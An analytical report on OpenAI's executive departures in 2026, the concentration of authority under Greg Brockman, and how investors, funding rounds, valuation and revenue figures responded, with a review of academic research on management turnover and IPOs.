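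OpenAI did not dispute the amount of change, saying that it was moving exceptionally fast and wasn't afraid to reorganize. An investor with a large holding in the company similarly told the Financial Times that companies often put their organization in order before going public, and that some exits were for health reasons and others were a clean-up. Like OpenAI's other backers, this investor had a reason to sound relaxed, but the description fits what is known about the individual cases fairly well. Other investors worried about the turnover and a lack of focus.

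The article also identified a pattern of executives moving to new or loosely defined jobs shortly before they left. Lightcap had gone from chief operating officer to special projects. Weil, the former product chief, had moved to science, and Achiam had become chief futurist after leading the mission alignment team. Simo's title had also changed, and the host of The Verge's podcast recalled thinking at the time that the new arrangement wouldn't last.

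If those moves were the first step out, the important decisions came months before the announcements. Lightcap lost most of his operating role in April, before OpenAI disclosed its draft prospectus, so his exit in August may have been the end of an earlier process rather than a reaction to something he had just learned about the IPO. The changes in job titles in the spring would have given investors an earlier warning. But the pattern doesn't prove that OpenAI was pushing people out. Someone who already wants to leave may ask for a lighter job first, and a company may create one to delay losing that person.

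Malone's case looks similar, although his title never changed. He had reported directly to Brockman, but after a reorganization he reported to Sachin Katti, the vice president who now led the infrastructure group. OpenAI had split its computing and infrastructure operations into three teams in March, according to *OpenAI's Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs Amid Leadership Changes* (Oladimeji, 2026). Keith Heyde, an infrastructure chief who had worked with Malone, also left earlier in the year.

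TechCrunch found it unsurprising that Malone would leave after suddenly dropping several levels in the company hierarchy. It still considered the exit striking because its writer saw investment in computing capacity as OpenAI's main advantage over its rivals. The Next Web pointed to a change in the work. Malone had joined to build data centers, but OpenAI was reviving plans to lease whole facilities, which involves more contract negotiation than construction management. Either reason would be enough to explain a departure, without any private pessimism about the company. Neither Malone nor OpenAI has confirmed either one.

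So many reorganizations disrupt a company even if each one was sensible. Each time, employees have to learn who can approve their work, and customers may have to get used to a new contact. They also make it hard to judge any leader, because four months under one structure is too short to separate a manager's results from their predecessor's. That weakens the claim that OpenAI was clearing out underperformers, because Dresser had held her expanded job only since April.

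### How authority gathered under Brockman

Brockman, who gained most from these changes, had a varied record as a manager. According to TechCrunch, he lost most of his management duties in 2019, when Altman became chief executive. When he became president in 2022, OpenAI (2022) said his job combined company strategy with writing code himself, and that he was focused on training its main AI systems. By late 2025 he was in charge of building computing infrastructure, he told Fortune (2025).

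Brockman's responsibilities grew much faster in 2026. When Simo went on leave in early April, he took over product for what the company expected to be several weeks, Fortune (2026) reported. A reorganization then gave him the "scaling" division, which covers most commercial work, and in July he formally succeeded Simo. When Dresser left, he also took on some of the duties she had inherited from Lightcap. According to The Verge, he ended up with product strategy, ChatGPT and other consumer services, advertising, core infrastructure and the enterprise business. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads product, told TechCrunch that he likes to say everyone reports to Greg in the end. Parekh noted that Brockman reports only to Altman.

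Field thought Brockman had filled a gap left by the departures rather than followed a plan. But if Brockman made the phone call that The Information described, he caused at least one of those departures.

Putting so much under one person can make a company faster. Field said every OpenAI executive has had to deal with arguments over computing capacity, because research teams complain they get too little and product teams want all of it. When different executives run infrastructure and products, each can defend a share, and the dispute goes up to the chief executive. Brockman can settle much of it himself, and he has the engineering background to judge what a system needs. Field could imagine investors being thrilled with the arrangement. An Axios source called him "a founder in founder mode" who was meeting more customers and teams than ever.

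The same arrangement raises key-person risk. If Brockman fell ill, quit or made a serious mistake, nearly every product would be affected at once. His duties also conflict. Field pointed out that health, personal finance, consumer and business services handle data in very different ways, and one person now has to decide between them. Several people who could have taken over parts of the job, including Simo, Lightcap and Dresser, had left their posts. OpenAI does have other managers. Katti runs infrastructure day to day, and in August Brockman promoted Joy Jiao, who had been at the company since 2022, to head of life sciences. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of them could do Brockman's whole job.

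Brockman's claim to be a constant also needs qualifying, because he has been closely tied to OpenAI since its founding but hasn't always been present or in charge of much. In November 2023 he quit within hours of the board's decision to remove Altman, though the board had wanted him to stay, but not as its chairman, according to Giles (2023). Both men soon returned. Brockman was also away on sabbatical in 2024. TechCrunch cited Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* as describing him as a disruptive figure who encouraged internal rivalry, despite his undeniable contribution to GPT-4.

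Brockman followed Altman out of OpenAI in 2023, so investors shouldn't treat the two as independent safeguards of continuity. His loyalty probably helps them work together, but it also raises the chance of losing both. Suppose, hypothetically, that each had a 5% chance of leaving in a given year. The chance of losing both would be 0.25% if their decisions were unrelated, and 5%, or twenty times as high, if Brockman always left when Altman did.

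### From September to December

Brockman became still more visible in the autumn. *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026) described him as the face of the September 3 launch of Astra, OpenAI's new model. The Information later reported that he was pushing the company towards cybersecurity. Rajic had come from a cybersecurity company, so this direction suited his experience better than Dresser's. OpenAI had already changed its emphasis several times that year.

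Rajic's own results are hard to judge because, by early December, he had been in the job for only a little over three months. Large contracts take a long time to negotiate, so many of the deals OpenAI signed in the autumn would have begun under Dresser. Renewals and new contracts in the first half of 2027 will be a fairer test, as will the number of regional sales leaders who stay. Voss resigned from the Americas post before he could have had much influence on her decision.

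Brockman has less freedom to act than the formal reporting lines suggest. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, October 2026) uses internal Slack messages to reconstruct a dispute between Brockman and the staff. The account begins on June 1, when Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of a company blog post on AI policy. An investor could welcome the outcome as a check on a powerful executive or worry that it would slow decisions.

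A more serious conflict became public on October 1, when *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026) reported that the company had dismissed Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, accusing them of sharing confidential material. A week later the three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leaders. *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (SecurityWeek, 2026) reported that they accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety and warned that their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns.

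OpenAI responded the next morning that "a thorough investigation" had found that the researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Both sides could be right, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a valid concern, and even fair enforcement of the rule can frighten others into silence.

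OpenAI had spent months reorganizing its safety work before the dismissals. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that when the head of safety left in July, the company planned to put one executive in charge of both research and safety. At the end of that month, OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team, which had assessed whether models could cause severe or catastrophic harm, and divided its duties among existing groups. According to 龙's summary of a Financial Times article, Brockman explained that more capable models needed stronger safeguards and that OpenAI was building safety and security more deeply into model development. That could bring safety staff into decisions earlier, but it could also leave them reporting to people whose main task is to finish the model.

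The three researchers were not executives, but investors depend on employees to report problems before a product fails or a regulator steps in. The July security failure gave investors a specific reason to care whether staff would still report them.

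## What investors did with their money

OpenAI was not listed on an exchange, so investors who disliked the August departures could not sell their shares there. When a listed company loses its sales chief, its share price adjusts within minutes, and anyone can compare it with the previous day's. Outsiders have to gauge the reaction to OpenAI's departures from tender offers, secondary-market quotes, funding rounds, and the share prices of listed companies that own part of OpenAI. None of these gives a price between August 11 and August 25 that isolates the effect of the news.

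### Shares of SoftBank and other listed backers

The share prices of OpenAI's listed backers change every trading day. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) named three such backers: SoftBank and Nvidia were each investing $30 billion, and Amazon $50 billion. News that lowers OpenAI's value also lowers the value of those stakes, so the backers' shares should slip.

How far a backer's shares slip depends on how much of its value lies in OpenAI. If OpenAI lost 10% of its value, a hypothetical $3 trillion company with a $50 billion stake would lose $5 billion, or less than 0.2% of its value, which is smaller than an ordinary day's movement. A $150 billion company with a $60 billion stake would lose 4%, which might be noticeable.

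SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, is the most promising of the three because investing is its main business. But it has debts and many other holdings, and its shares follow the general mood about AI. Anyone measuring how the shares reacted to Dresser's exit on August 13 would have to remove the effect of the week's other events, including the strong sales figures OpenAI showed investors on August 14. Nvidia and Amazon supply OpenAI with chips and computing capacity, so their shares respond to how much OpenAI spends as well as to what it is worth.

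Some effects also reach backers late. In November, OpenAI raised money at a lower valuation than it had first sought. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, wrote that the gap was affecting two giant companies, with one facing a hit to its accounts and the other depending more on the flow of funding.

### The tender offer of almost $7 billion

News of an employee share sale came out on August 10, a day before Lightcap announced his exit. *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian article written under a pen name, reports that OpenAI bought almost $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, without any outside investors. The price was based on the March valuation of $852 billion, so the employees sold about 0.8% of the company.

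OpenAI was the only buyer, so the price is not evidence of demand from outside investors. The company reused a valuation that investors had agreed to more than four months earlier, and employees could sell at that price or keep their shares. The sale also came too early to reflect any reaction to Lightcap's or Dresser's departure.

Someone with nearly all their wealth in one unlisted company may want to sell some shares even if they expect the price to rise, so the tender doesn't show that the sellers were pessimistic either. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported in June that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion, and quoted a description of tenders as "just a release valve for liquidity". The sellers did miss a large gain, since every $10 million of shares sold in the tender would have been worth about $14.7 million at the valuation investors accepted in November, ignoring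 the effect of any new shares.

The tender might help explain why several people left at about the same time, since employees who already wanted to go had a reason to wait until they had sold some shares. But OpenAI let former employees sell too, so leaving early did not necessarily mean missing the sale. The tender also cost OpenAI $7 billion shortly before it sought more cash. That is almost two-thirds of the $11 billion that investors sent the company in early November.

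### Private quotes before and after the exits

Secondary-market quotes were somewhat above the tender price in July. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) cited a Business Insider report that OpenAI's shares were trading at an implied valuation of around $908 billion, about 7% above the March figure. The article appeared on July 10, the day after Simo gave up her post, too soon for the quotes to reflect much reaction.

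The same article explains why such quotes can mislead. Anthropic's shares implied a valuation of $1.2 trillion, up from $965 billion in its May funding round. Brokers said there were almost no sellers. When hardly anyone will sell, a few eager buyers can push the price up without any new revenue or product to justify it. The implied valuation applies that price to every share in the company, even though only a small number could be sold at it.

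The closest thing to a quote from the days after Dresser's exit is in an August 18 article from 乐天, which reported that buyers had shown more interest over the summer but that quotes were still near the March round's $852 billion valuation. This doesn't establish that the departures lowered the price. A move from $908 billion to $852 billion would be a fall of 6%, but the article gave no exact price, date or platform, and "near" could easily include $908 billion. A proper comparison would need prices from one platform just before and just after the news, adjusted for any change in the price of Anthropic and other AI companies over the same days.

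Nasdaq Private Market, a platform for unlisted shares, publishes a price that could in principle supply such a series. EconoTimes' *Reported OpenAI Funding Talks Put $1.25 Trillion Contract in Focus* (2026) explains that Polymarket, a betting site, uses this price to settle a contract on whether OpenAI will reach $1.25 trillion by December 31. Reports on the August exits did not quote the price. Even a daily price may rest on few trades, and the contract's odds are a less direct measure of the company's value because they reflect what bettors expect that price to be.

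### How backers responded in August

OpenAI's executives met investors on August 14, the day after news of Dresser's exit. According to 乐天, they would not discuss when OpenAI would go public, citing the confidential filing.

Josh Kushner, whose firm Thrive is an important investor in OpenAI, had already helped with the sales vacancy by introducing Rajic to the company, a person familiar with the matter said in the same account. OpenAI named Rajic when it announced Dresser's exit, so the introduction must have come earlier, and Kushner may have known a change was likely. Other backers had not expected the exit. If both accounts are right, some of OpenAI's owners knew much more about its management than others did.

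The clearest report that the departures affected investors' mood came on August 19, when CNBC described Friar's remarks at a staff meeting. Dina relayed that some investors were nervous after the series of exits. They also wanted a clearer view of OpenAI's finances before it listed. The report did not describe any investors selling shares or withholding money.

### Changes to the IPO date

At that staff meeting, Friar said OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, or sooner if the business kept growing fast. She called the IPO "a milestone, another fundraise" and argued that the $122 billion from the March round let the company choose when to go public.

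Altman ruled out the "or sooner" three weeks later, saying in an interview on September 11 that the listing would not come in 2026 because safety concerns made it "an ill-advised moment to go public". Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, called this the first on-the-record confirmation and noted that AI researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, setting off calls to slow the industry down.

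Neither Friar nor Altman mentioned management turnover, but they would have had little reason to, since a chief executive would rather discuss safety than vacancies. There were other plausible reasons for a delay, at least one of which predated the August exits. The Information had reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027 because Altman insisted on a valuation of at least $1 trillion. The banks had also warned, after sharp swings in SpaceX's shares, that individual investors might have little interest in OpenAI's offering.

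By early December OpenAI had narrowed its expected listing to the first half of 2027, early in the range Altman had left open when he ruled out 2026 in September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) presented this as a move from 2026. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, described it as a result of Anthropic's listing, but Anthropic did not list until November.

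### The funding round from September to December

Friar had told staff in August that the money raised in March gave OpenAI flexibility, but in September the company began seeking about $30 billion more at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. According to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026), OpenAI pitched the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO. Kitson gave a more defensive motive, saying OpenAI wanted a stronger financial position in case its 2027 listing was delayed.

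Some investors objected to OpenAI's proposed valuation of $1.4 trillion, and on October 22 news came out that the company would accept $1.25 trillion. It told investors that it wanted signatures by the end of the following week. Investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading the funding round with Coatue, a US investment firm.

On October 30, the day of the deadline, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had lowered its fundraising target to about $20 billion, and that some investors had reduced their commitments as AI stocks fell. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) listed Founders Fund, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz among those who still planned to invest. Investors had committed about $11 billion by then, or 37% of the original target, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026).

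Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cited Bloomberg's sources as saying that investors had wired $11 billion on November 6 and that up to $9 billion more could follow. Six days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) relayed a post on X that cited a CNBC report of a $15 billion total. At the beginning of December, OpenAI was still trying to raise the full $20 billion.

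The final valuation is about 47% above the $852 billion of March and 11% below the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI first sought. Friar compared it with the March valuation, saying it was almost one and a half times as high, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). Kitson reported that OpenAI irritated some backers by describing the lower valuation as a benefit.

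Reports disagree on whether $1.25 trillion includes the new money. CNBC reported that it does not, which would make it a pre-money valuation. HedgeCo.Net wrote that the Financial Times had called it post-money. Outsiders can't settle this without the terms of the deal, but the difference is small. If OpenAI raises the full $20 billion, the pre-money valuation is either $1.25 trillion or $1.23 trillion. Someone who bought in March would then have a gain of 47% or 44%, measured from the earlier post-money valuation to the new pre-money one.

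A funding round is better evidence than a secondary quote, because large investors can study documents, question managers and negotiate before committing billions. They also had about two months to consider the August departures. But investors can gain more than shares from a round. The Emirati investors' deal would give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in their region, so they may also have expected to earn money from OpenAI as a customer. Investors in private rounds often get protections that ordinary shareholders lack, such as a right to be paid first if someone buys the company at a low price. Valuing the whole company at the price of these protected shares can overstate its worth.

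Large investors paid much more than in March despite the departures, but the departures may still have lowered the valuation. Dujmovic had used a 10% discount for management and governance as an illustration. If investors had applied that discount in November, their valuation without it would have been $1.39 trillion, almost the same as the original target. The match is a coincidence of round numbers, but it shows that the size of the cut from that target isn't enough to determine its cause.

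The timing is slightly more helpful, and it counts modestly against a discount for executive turnover. OpenAI chose the $1.4 trillion target within weeks of losing Dresser and Malone, when prospective investors already knew about both exits. It cut the price in late October, after investors had learned that revenue was lower than they had thought and AI stocks had fallen. This evidence is only modest because the $1.4 trillion was OpenAI's own asking price, which investors may never have been willing to pay.

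### Fast growth and a $20 billion revenue correction

Revenue growth is the most obvious reason investors paid more in November than in March. OpenAI's run rate was $24 billion in March and passed $40 billion by mid-August. Parekh's figure of 35% growth since the start of the quarter implies a run rate of about $30 billion at the beginning of July. The run rate therefore grew by roughly a quarter in the three months after March, and by more than a third in the next six weeks or so.

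New models probably account for much of that acceleration. Brockman said in November that growth had slowed in the first half of the year and picked up after the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, according to Deutscher. He also credited OpenAI's coding tools and workplace product. 乐天 reported that Codex grew from 5 million users in June to more than 10 million by late July.

The slow first half is also relevant to the dispute over why Dresser left. An anonymous source had said the exits were meant to remove underperforming leaders, which was hard to reconcile with the growth reported in August. But if sales had been disappointing until a new model arrived, Brockman might have credited the product with most of the recovery and still wanted a different sales chief. Poor sales would then be a cause of Dresser's exit, even though she had no control over when the new model would be ready. Investors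 who treated the slow sales and her exit as separate concerns would be counting the same problem twice.

OpenAI told investors in September that its annualized revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month before, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). The Financial Times made this public in early October. The earlier figure, close to $70 billion, probably measured something different from the $40 billion figure of mid-August, because revenue can hardly have grown by three-quarters within weeks. Deutscher described the $50 billion as net revenue, which normally means revenue after deductions such as payments passed on to partners.

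OpenAI later said that annualized revenue had risen by 70% in the third quarter. A rise of that size from about $30 billion gives $51 billion, so the lower figure fits the company's other numbers well. Deutscher's report of a 77% increase over a year conflicts with them, because it would put revenue at $28 billion in the autumn of 2025, higher than in March 2026.

Dividing each valuation by annualized revenue shows how much investors paid, or OpenAI asked, for each dollar of sales. The figures are approximate because OpenAI may have defined revenue differently at different times.

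| Price | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| March round | $852 billion | $24 billion | $35.50 |
| August tender | $852 billion | $40 billion | $21 |
| September target, earlier revenue figure | $1.4 trillion | Nearly $70 billion | $20 |
| September target, corrected revenue | $1.4 trillion | $50 billion | $28 |
| November investments | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | $25 |

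Revenue was almost 30% lower than investors had heard, but OpenAI cut its price by only 11%. An investor who was willing to pay $20 per dollar of revenue in September would have valued OpenAI at only $1 trillion after the correction. The correction is therefore more than large enough to explain the price cut, even if the departures had no effect.

Investors paid about 30% less per dollar of revenue than in March. Management turnover may explain part of that decline, but so may lower growth expectations, heavier losses and the fall in AI shares. Investors also usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company grows, because revenue of $50 billion is harder to double than revenue of $24 billion. The overall decline doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

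### Falling AI shares and Anthropic's listing

The fall in AI stocks is the only cause reporters linked directly to smaller commitments. On October 30, the day of OpenAI's deadline, the Nasdaq fell 2.9%, leaving it 7.8% below its record close of October 6. Alphabet's shares had fallen 12% the day before, after it published its results, as Dina noted. Falling share prices make a private round less attractive because investors can buy listed AI companies more cheaply. They also leave funds with less money, and a stake in OpenAI is still hard to sell.

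News of OpenAI's lower revenue may have contributed to the decline, since SiliconANGLE reported on October 8 that AI stocks had dropped in response. But investors had much wider worries. They doubted that large technology companies would earn enough from their data centers and chips, and after the Democrats won the midterm elections in November, they also feared stricter regulation. One investor told the Financial Times that the "air has come out of the bubble", according to Landymore.

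Anthropic then gave investors another place to put their money. Reuters had reported on October 19 that OpenAI was hurrying to secure commitments before Anthropic listed, because both companies were approaching some of the same investors. In November, Anthropic raised a record $81 billion, about four times what OpenAI was still seeking, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Some had expected more. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO".

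Anthropic's listing hurt OpenAI in two ways. Funds that wanted a stake in a leading AI laboratory could now buy shares they could sell on any trading day, and they could compare the two companies' accounts. Anthropic's filing showed third-quarter revenue about twelve times that of a year earlier. OpenAI's operating loss in a single quarter, around $13.5 billion, was larger than all of Anthropic's losses since its founding. Kitson reported that some investors no longer thought the two companies deserved similar valuations.

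### The reasons investors gave for holding back

In the reports on OpenAI's autumn fundraising, no investor cited executive turnover as a reason for cutting a commitment. Investors' main concern was valuation, followed by OpenAI's ability to raise cash, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). Kitson also reported complaints about non-binding spending commitments and annualized revenue figures that investors found ambiguous. Landymore mentioned frustration with the opacity of OpenAI's finances and how quickly it was spending.

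The size of the losses explains the concern about cash. At an operating loss of $13.5 billion a quarter, or $4.5 billion a month, the full $20 billion would last about four and a half months. This is a rough estimate, because operating losses usually include some costs that a company doesn't pay in cash. OpenAI also had more than $665 billion of chip and data center commitments by July, according to The Information, and Kitson noted that the lack of official credit ratings makes affordable loans hard to get. Much of this money would go to the kind of projects Malone had managed, but investors complained about the amount, not about who was in charge of spending it.

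OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that its number of business customers had doubled and forecasting that revenue would triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. A valuation of $1.25 trillion is about 12 times the 2027 forecast. Investors who believed the forecast could consider that reasonable for a company growing so fast, but after the September correction they had less reason to accept OpenAI's numbers without question.

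In August, when the exits were fresh, CNBC reported that some investors were nervous about them. The autumn reports contain many investor complaints about OpenAI's accounts, its spending and even its manner, but none about turnover. The investors spoke anonymously and criticized so much else that politeness probably didn't keep them from criticizing its management. The lack of complaints about turnover suggests that the concern had faded or that larger worries had overtaken it.

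The departures could still have influenced some investors' decisions. Reporters spoke to a small share of the people who considered the round, and those who declined did not have to explain why. One adviser to wealthy individuals told the Financial Times that no clients were interested, without giving each client's reasons. Doubts about management can also appear as objections to the price. An investor who expects a new sales team to miss its targets may offer less, and a reporter would record that as a concern about valuation.

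SoftBank and Sequoia were among the investors expected to contribute to the rest of the round in December. Some analysts warned that OpenAI might have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion to complete it unless markets improved considerably.

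## What research says about management turnover and share offerings

It is impossible to tell from a single funding round how much a few departures affected the price, because other factors moved it too. Researchers can better estimate the effect by comparing hundreds of companies, only some of which lost leaders. Few of those companies resembled OpenAI, so the results don't apply to it directly.

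### When an exit tells outsiders something

Insiders know more about a company than the people buying its shares, and buyers can't rely on asking whether it is sound, because every seller would say yes. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that an action can convey this kind of information if it is easier for those with something good to reveal than for everyone else. In his main example, education, an employer can infer ability from a degree if able workers find studying easier, even if they learned nothing useful. Hayne Leland and David Pyle applied the idea to share sales in 1977. An owner who keeps a large stake ties up wealth in one risky asset, which makes sense mainly for someone who expects the business to do well, so buyers can treat the stake as good news.

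An executive who gives up unvested shares looks like the same signal in reverse, which is why McCormick's "red flag" post sounded persuasive. But executives also leave because of illness, a quarrel or a better job. An exit is informative only if executives leave troubled companies more often than sound ones, and Bayes' rule shows by how much:

odds of trouble after the exit = odds before × (chance of the exit if troubled ÷ chance of the exit if sound)

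Suppose a buyer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a company is hiding serious trouble. All the percentages here are invented.

| Situation | Chance of exit if troubled | Chance of exit if sound | Suspicion after the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives seldom leave sound companies | 30% | 5% | 60% |
| Executives often leave sound companies too | 30% | 20% | 27% |
| The executive falls ill | 2% | 2% | 20% |

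The same executive departure can triple a buyer's suspicion or barely change it, depending on how often executives leave healthy companies. The lack of this base rate therefore matters a lot in OpenAI's case.

This rule is easy to misuse with a long list of departures, because the odds can be multiplied once per exit only if each exit is separate evidence. Kaylin Voss, for one, may have left because Dresser did. In the middle row, troubled companies lose executives 1.5 times as often as sound ones, so treating thirteen exits as separate evidence would raise the estimated probability of trouble from 20% to 98%. The executives who stayed are also evidence, since each of them makes trouble slightly less likely.

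An executive's departure can matter to investors even if it reveals nothing about the company's prospects. Chemmanur, Simonyan and Tehranian (2012), in *The Role of Management Quality in the IPOs of Venture-Backed Entrepreneurial Firms*, explain why well-known managers reassure buyers. Senior managers deal with investors throughout their careers, and future employers care how those dealings went. A manager who hypes an overpriced share offering risks their reputation, so buyers can put some trust in a company whose managers have a lot to lose. If such a manager leaves because of illness, buyers lose that reassurance, even though the illness has nothing to do with the company's accounts.

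### How much investors care about the team

Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young private companies, tend to rank management above other factors when choosing investments. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2020) surveyed 885 of them at 681 firms for the paper *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* In a summary of the survey, Gornall (2019) reported that 95% of firms named the management team as an important factor and 47% named it as the most important. Another 37% put a business factor first, such as the product, market or business model. When asked to explain the results of past investments, 96% mentioned the team for successes and 92% for failures.

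People don't always choose the way they say they do, and "the team" is an easy explanation after the fact. The venture capitalists did not cite their own contributions as a reason for success or failure, which suggests some selective memory. The sample was also not random. Most respondents had graduated from top MBA programs or had been Kauffman Fellows, according to a 2016 summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). The survey also covered many investments in companies far younger than OpenAI. Valuation ranked fifth among all the factors but third for later-stage deals, which fits the complaints about price that OpenAI heard from investors in the autumn.

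*Attracting Early Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2017) describes an experiment that measured how investors responded to information about startups, rather than relying on what they said. For the study, AngelList, a website that introduces startups to investors, sent nearly 17,000 emails about startups to 4,500 active investors. The facts shown in each email varied at random, so one investor might see the founders' backgrounds while another reading about the same startup did not. Because of this randomization, a difference in response must come from the information rather than the quality of the startup.

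The average investor responded strongly to information about the founding team, but not clearly to information about the startup's progress or existing investors. The least experienced investors responded to all three. Bernstein told Stanford Graduate School of Business that investors with expertise in a startup's field, who could judge the idea for themselves, responded to the team as strongly as everyone else. That suggests they valued the founders' ability to carry out the plan, and didn't just take a good team as a sign of a good idea.

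Investors in the experiment could answer an email without committing to anything, and the team they were responding to had founded the startup. An investor considering a two-person company has little to judge besides its founders, while someone considering OpenAI in 2026 could look at billions of dollars in revenue and several years of products. The experiment supports the general claim that investors care who runs a company, but it can't show how much they would care about the departure of a sales chief who had been there for eight months.

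### New managers at companies that went public

If investors bet on teams, one might expect successful companies to keep theirs. Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009), in *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, found otherwise. They collected early business plans from 50 venture-backed companies that later went public, and compared each plan with the company's IPO prospectus and, where one existed, an annual report about three years after the listing. Only one company had changed its line of business by the IPO. Management changed much more. Of the chief executives at the IPO, 72% had held the job at the time of the business plan, and that fell to 44% by the annual report. (Seven of the companies had no chief executive at the start, and without them the first figure is 84%.)

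The findings on the next four executives are more relevant to OpenAI, since Altman has kept his job. On average, 54% of them were still in the top group at the IPO, a median of 34 months after the business plan, which means the group lost about 20% of its members a year. Roughly a quarter of those who left the group stayed at the company in another role, so the rate of departures from the company was closer to 14% a year. Over the three years after the IPO, the top group lost about 29% of its members a year.

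The 20% rate happens to match the made-up one used earlier to test Brockman's claim that OpenAI's turnover was not unusual. Assuming 60 leaders, which is still a guess, that rate gave a 6% chance of thirteen or more departures in eight months. The chance is about 0.5% at a rate of 14% a year and about 40% at the rate seen after an IPO. OpenAI's turnover therefore looks high for a company before its IPO but fairly ordinary for one after. Brockman has a reasonable argument because OpenAI, though unlisted, resembles a listed company in size and age.

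Kaplan and colleagues studied only companies that made it to an IPO, so any companies that management turnover ruined before then would be missing from the data. The sample is also small and old. Of the 50 companies, 31 listed between 1998 and 2000, during the dot-com boom. To check their results, they examined all the nonfinancial startups that listed in 2004 and found a similar pattern. About 7.5% had changed their line of business, and a founder was still chief executive at 49% of the venture-backed companies and 61% of the others. OpenAI's top two leaders both helped found it, so by this measure it has kept more of its original leadership than many companies do.

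The paper also offers a reason why turnover needn't be a bad sign. Companies that already had patents or important physical assets when they wrote their business plans were much less likely to keep a founder as chief executive. Three years after the IPO, the difference was about 44 percentage points, though that estimate rests on 32 companies. A company depends less on any one person when it owns valuable assets that would remain if people left. OpenAI has such assets in its models, brand and computing contracts. But, as Dujmovic argued, much of an AI laboratory's knowledge is hard to pass on, and a model can lose its lead within months.

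Larger samples confirm that leaders often change before a listing. Chahine and Zhang (2020), in *Change gears before speeding up*, studied 1,156 venture-backed IPOs in the United States. Of these companies, 472 (40.8%) changed chief executive between their first round of venture capital and the IPO, according to Rice Business' *When Are Venture Capitalists Likely To Replace a CEO?*. After adjusting for the fact that companies don't change leaders at random, Chahine and Zhang found that companies that had changed chief executive went public at higher valuations and improved their operating results more. Again, the sample excludes companies that never listed because a change of leader went badly.

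Companies with stronger management teams at the time of the IPO also tend to get a better reception. Chemmanur and Paeglis (2005), in *Management quality, certification, and initial public offerings*, found that companies with better and more reputable managers attracted more institutional investors and more reputable banks, and paid less to go public. Their shares also had less underpricing, the gap between the IPO price and the higher price at which a new share often starts trading. The sample excluded venture-backed companies, which seriously limits its relevance to OpenAI. Chemmanur, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Venture Capital Backing and the Top Management Team Quality*, studied 3,903 companies, with and without venture capital, that went public from 1993 to 2012. They combined eight indicators of a team's quality and reputation into one score, and found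 that a higher score went with a higher valuation and faster growth in operating performance after the IPO.

The score covers only the team in place when the company lists, and the researchers had no data on managers in the years before the IPO. A company could replace half its executives before listing and get the same score. By this kind of measure, OpenAI lost little when it replaced Dresser, a former chief executive of Slack, with Rajic, a former president of Wiz. The same is not true of Simo and Lightcap, because OpenAI mostly divided their work among people it already had.

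OpenAI's well-known backers can make up for part of that loss. In a 2012 paper, Chemmanur and colleagues found that a strong management team did less to attract reputable banks and reduce IPO costs when a company already had venture capital, since the investors' names provided some of the same reassurance. But a strong team raised valuations more at venture-backed companies, perhaps because experienced investors help good managers achieve more. So prominent backers might help OpenAI get through an IPO with a thinner team, though buyers could still pay less for the shares.

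### Replacing a leader and losing one

The effect of turnover is hard to measure because companies in trouble are more likely to change their leaders. A simple comparison would wrongly attribute their existing problems to the new leader. Ewens and Marx (2017) faced this problem in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, a study of 11,929 venture-backed startups founded between 1995 and 2008. About 15% had replaced at least one founder, and in the raw data those companies were less likely to reach an IPO or a sale.

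To separate cause from effect, Ewens and Marx needed something that changed how many founders were replaced without otherwise affecting the companies. They used changes in the law on non-compete agreements, which bar employees from leaving for a rival. Fourteen states made these agreements easier or harder to enforce at different times. Stricter enforcement made it harder for executives to change jobs, so investors had fewer candidates and startups replaced fewer founders. Among the replacements that the legal changes could account for, replacing a founder made an IPO or an attractive acquisition more likely. The effect was greater for founders in top posts, and apparently also when the founder left the company altogether.

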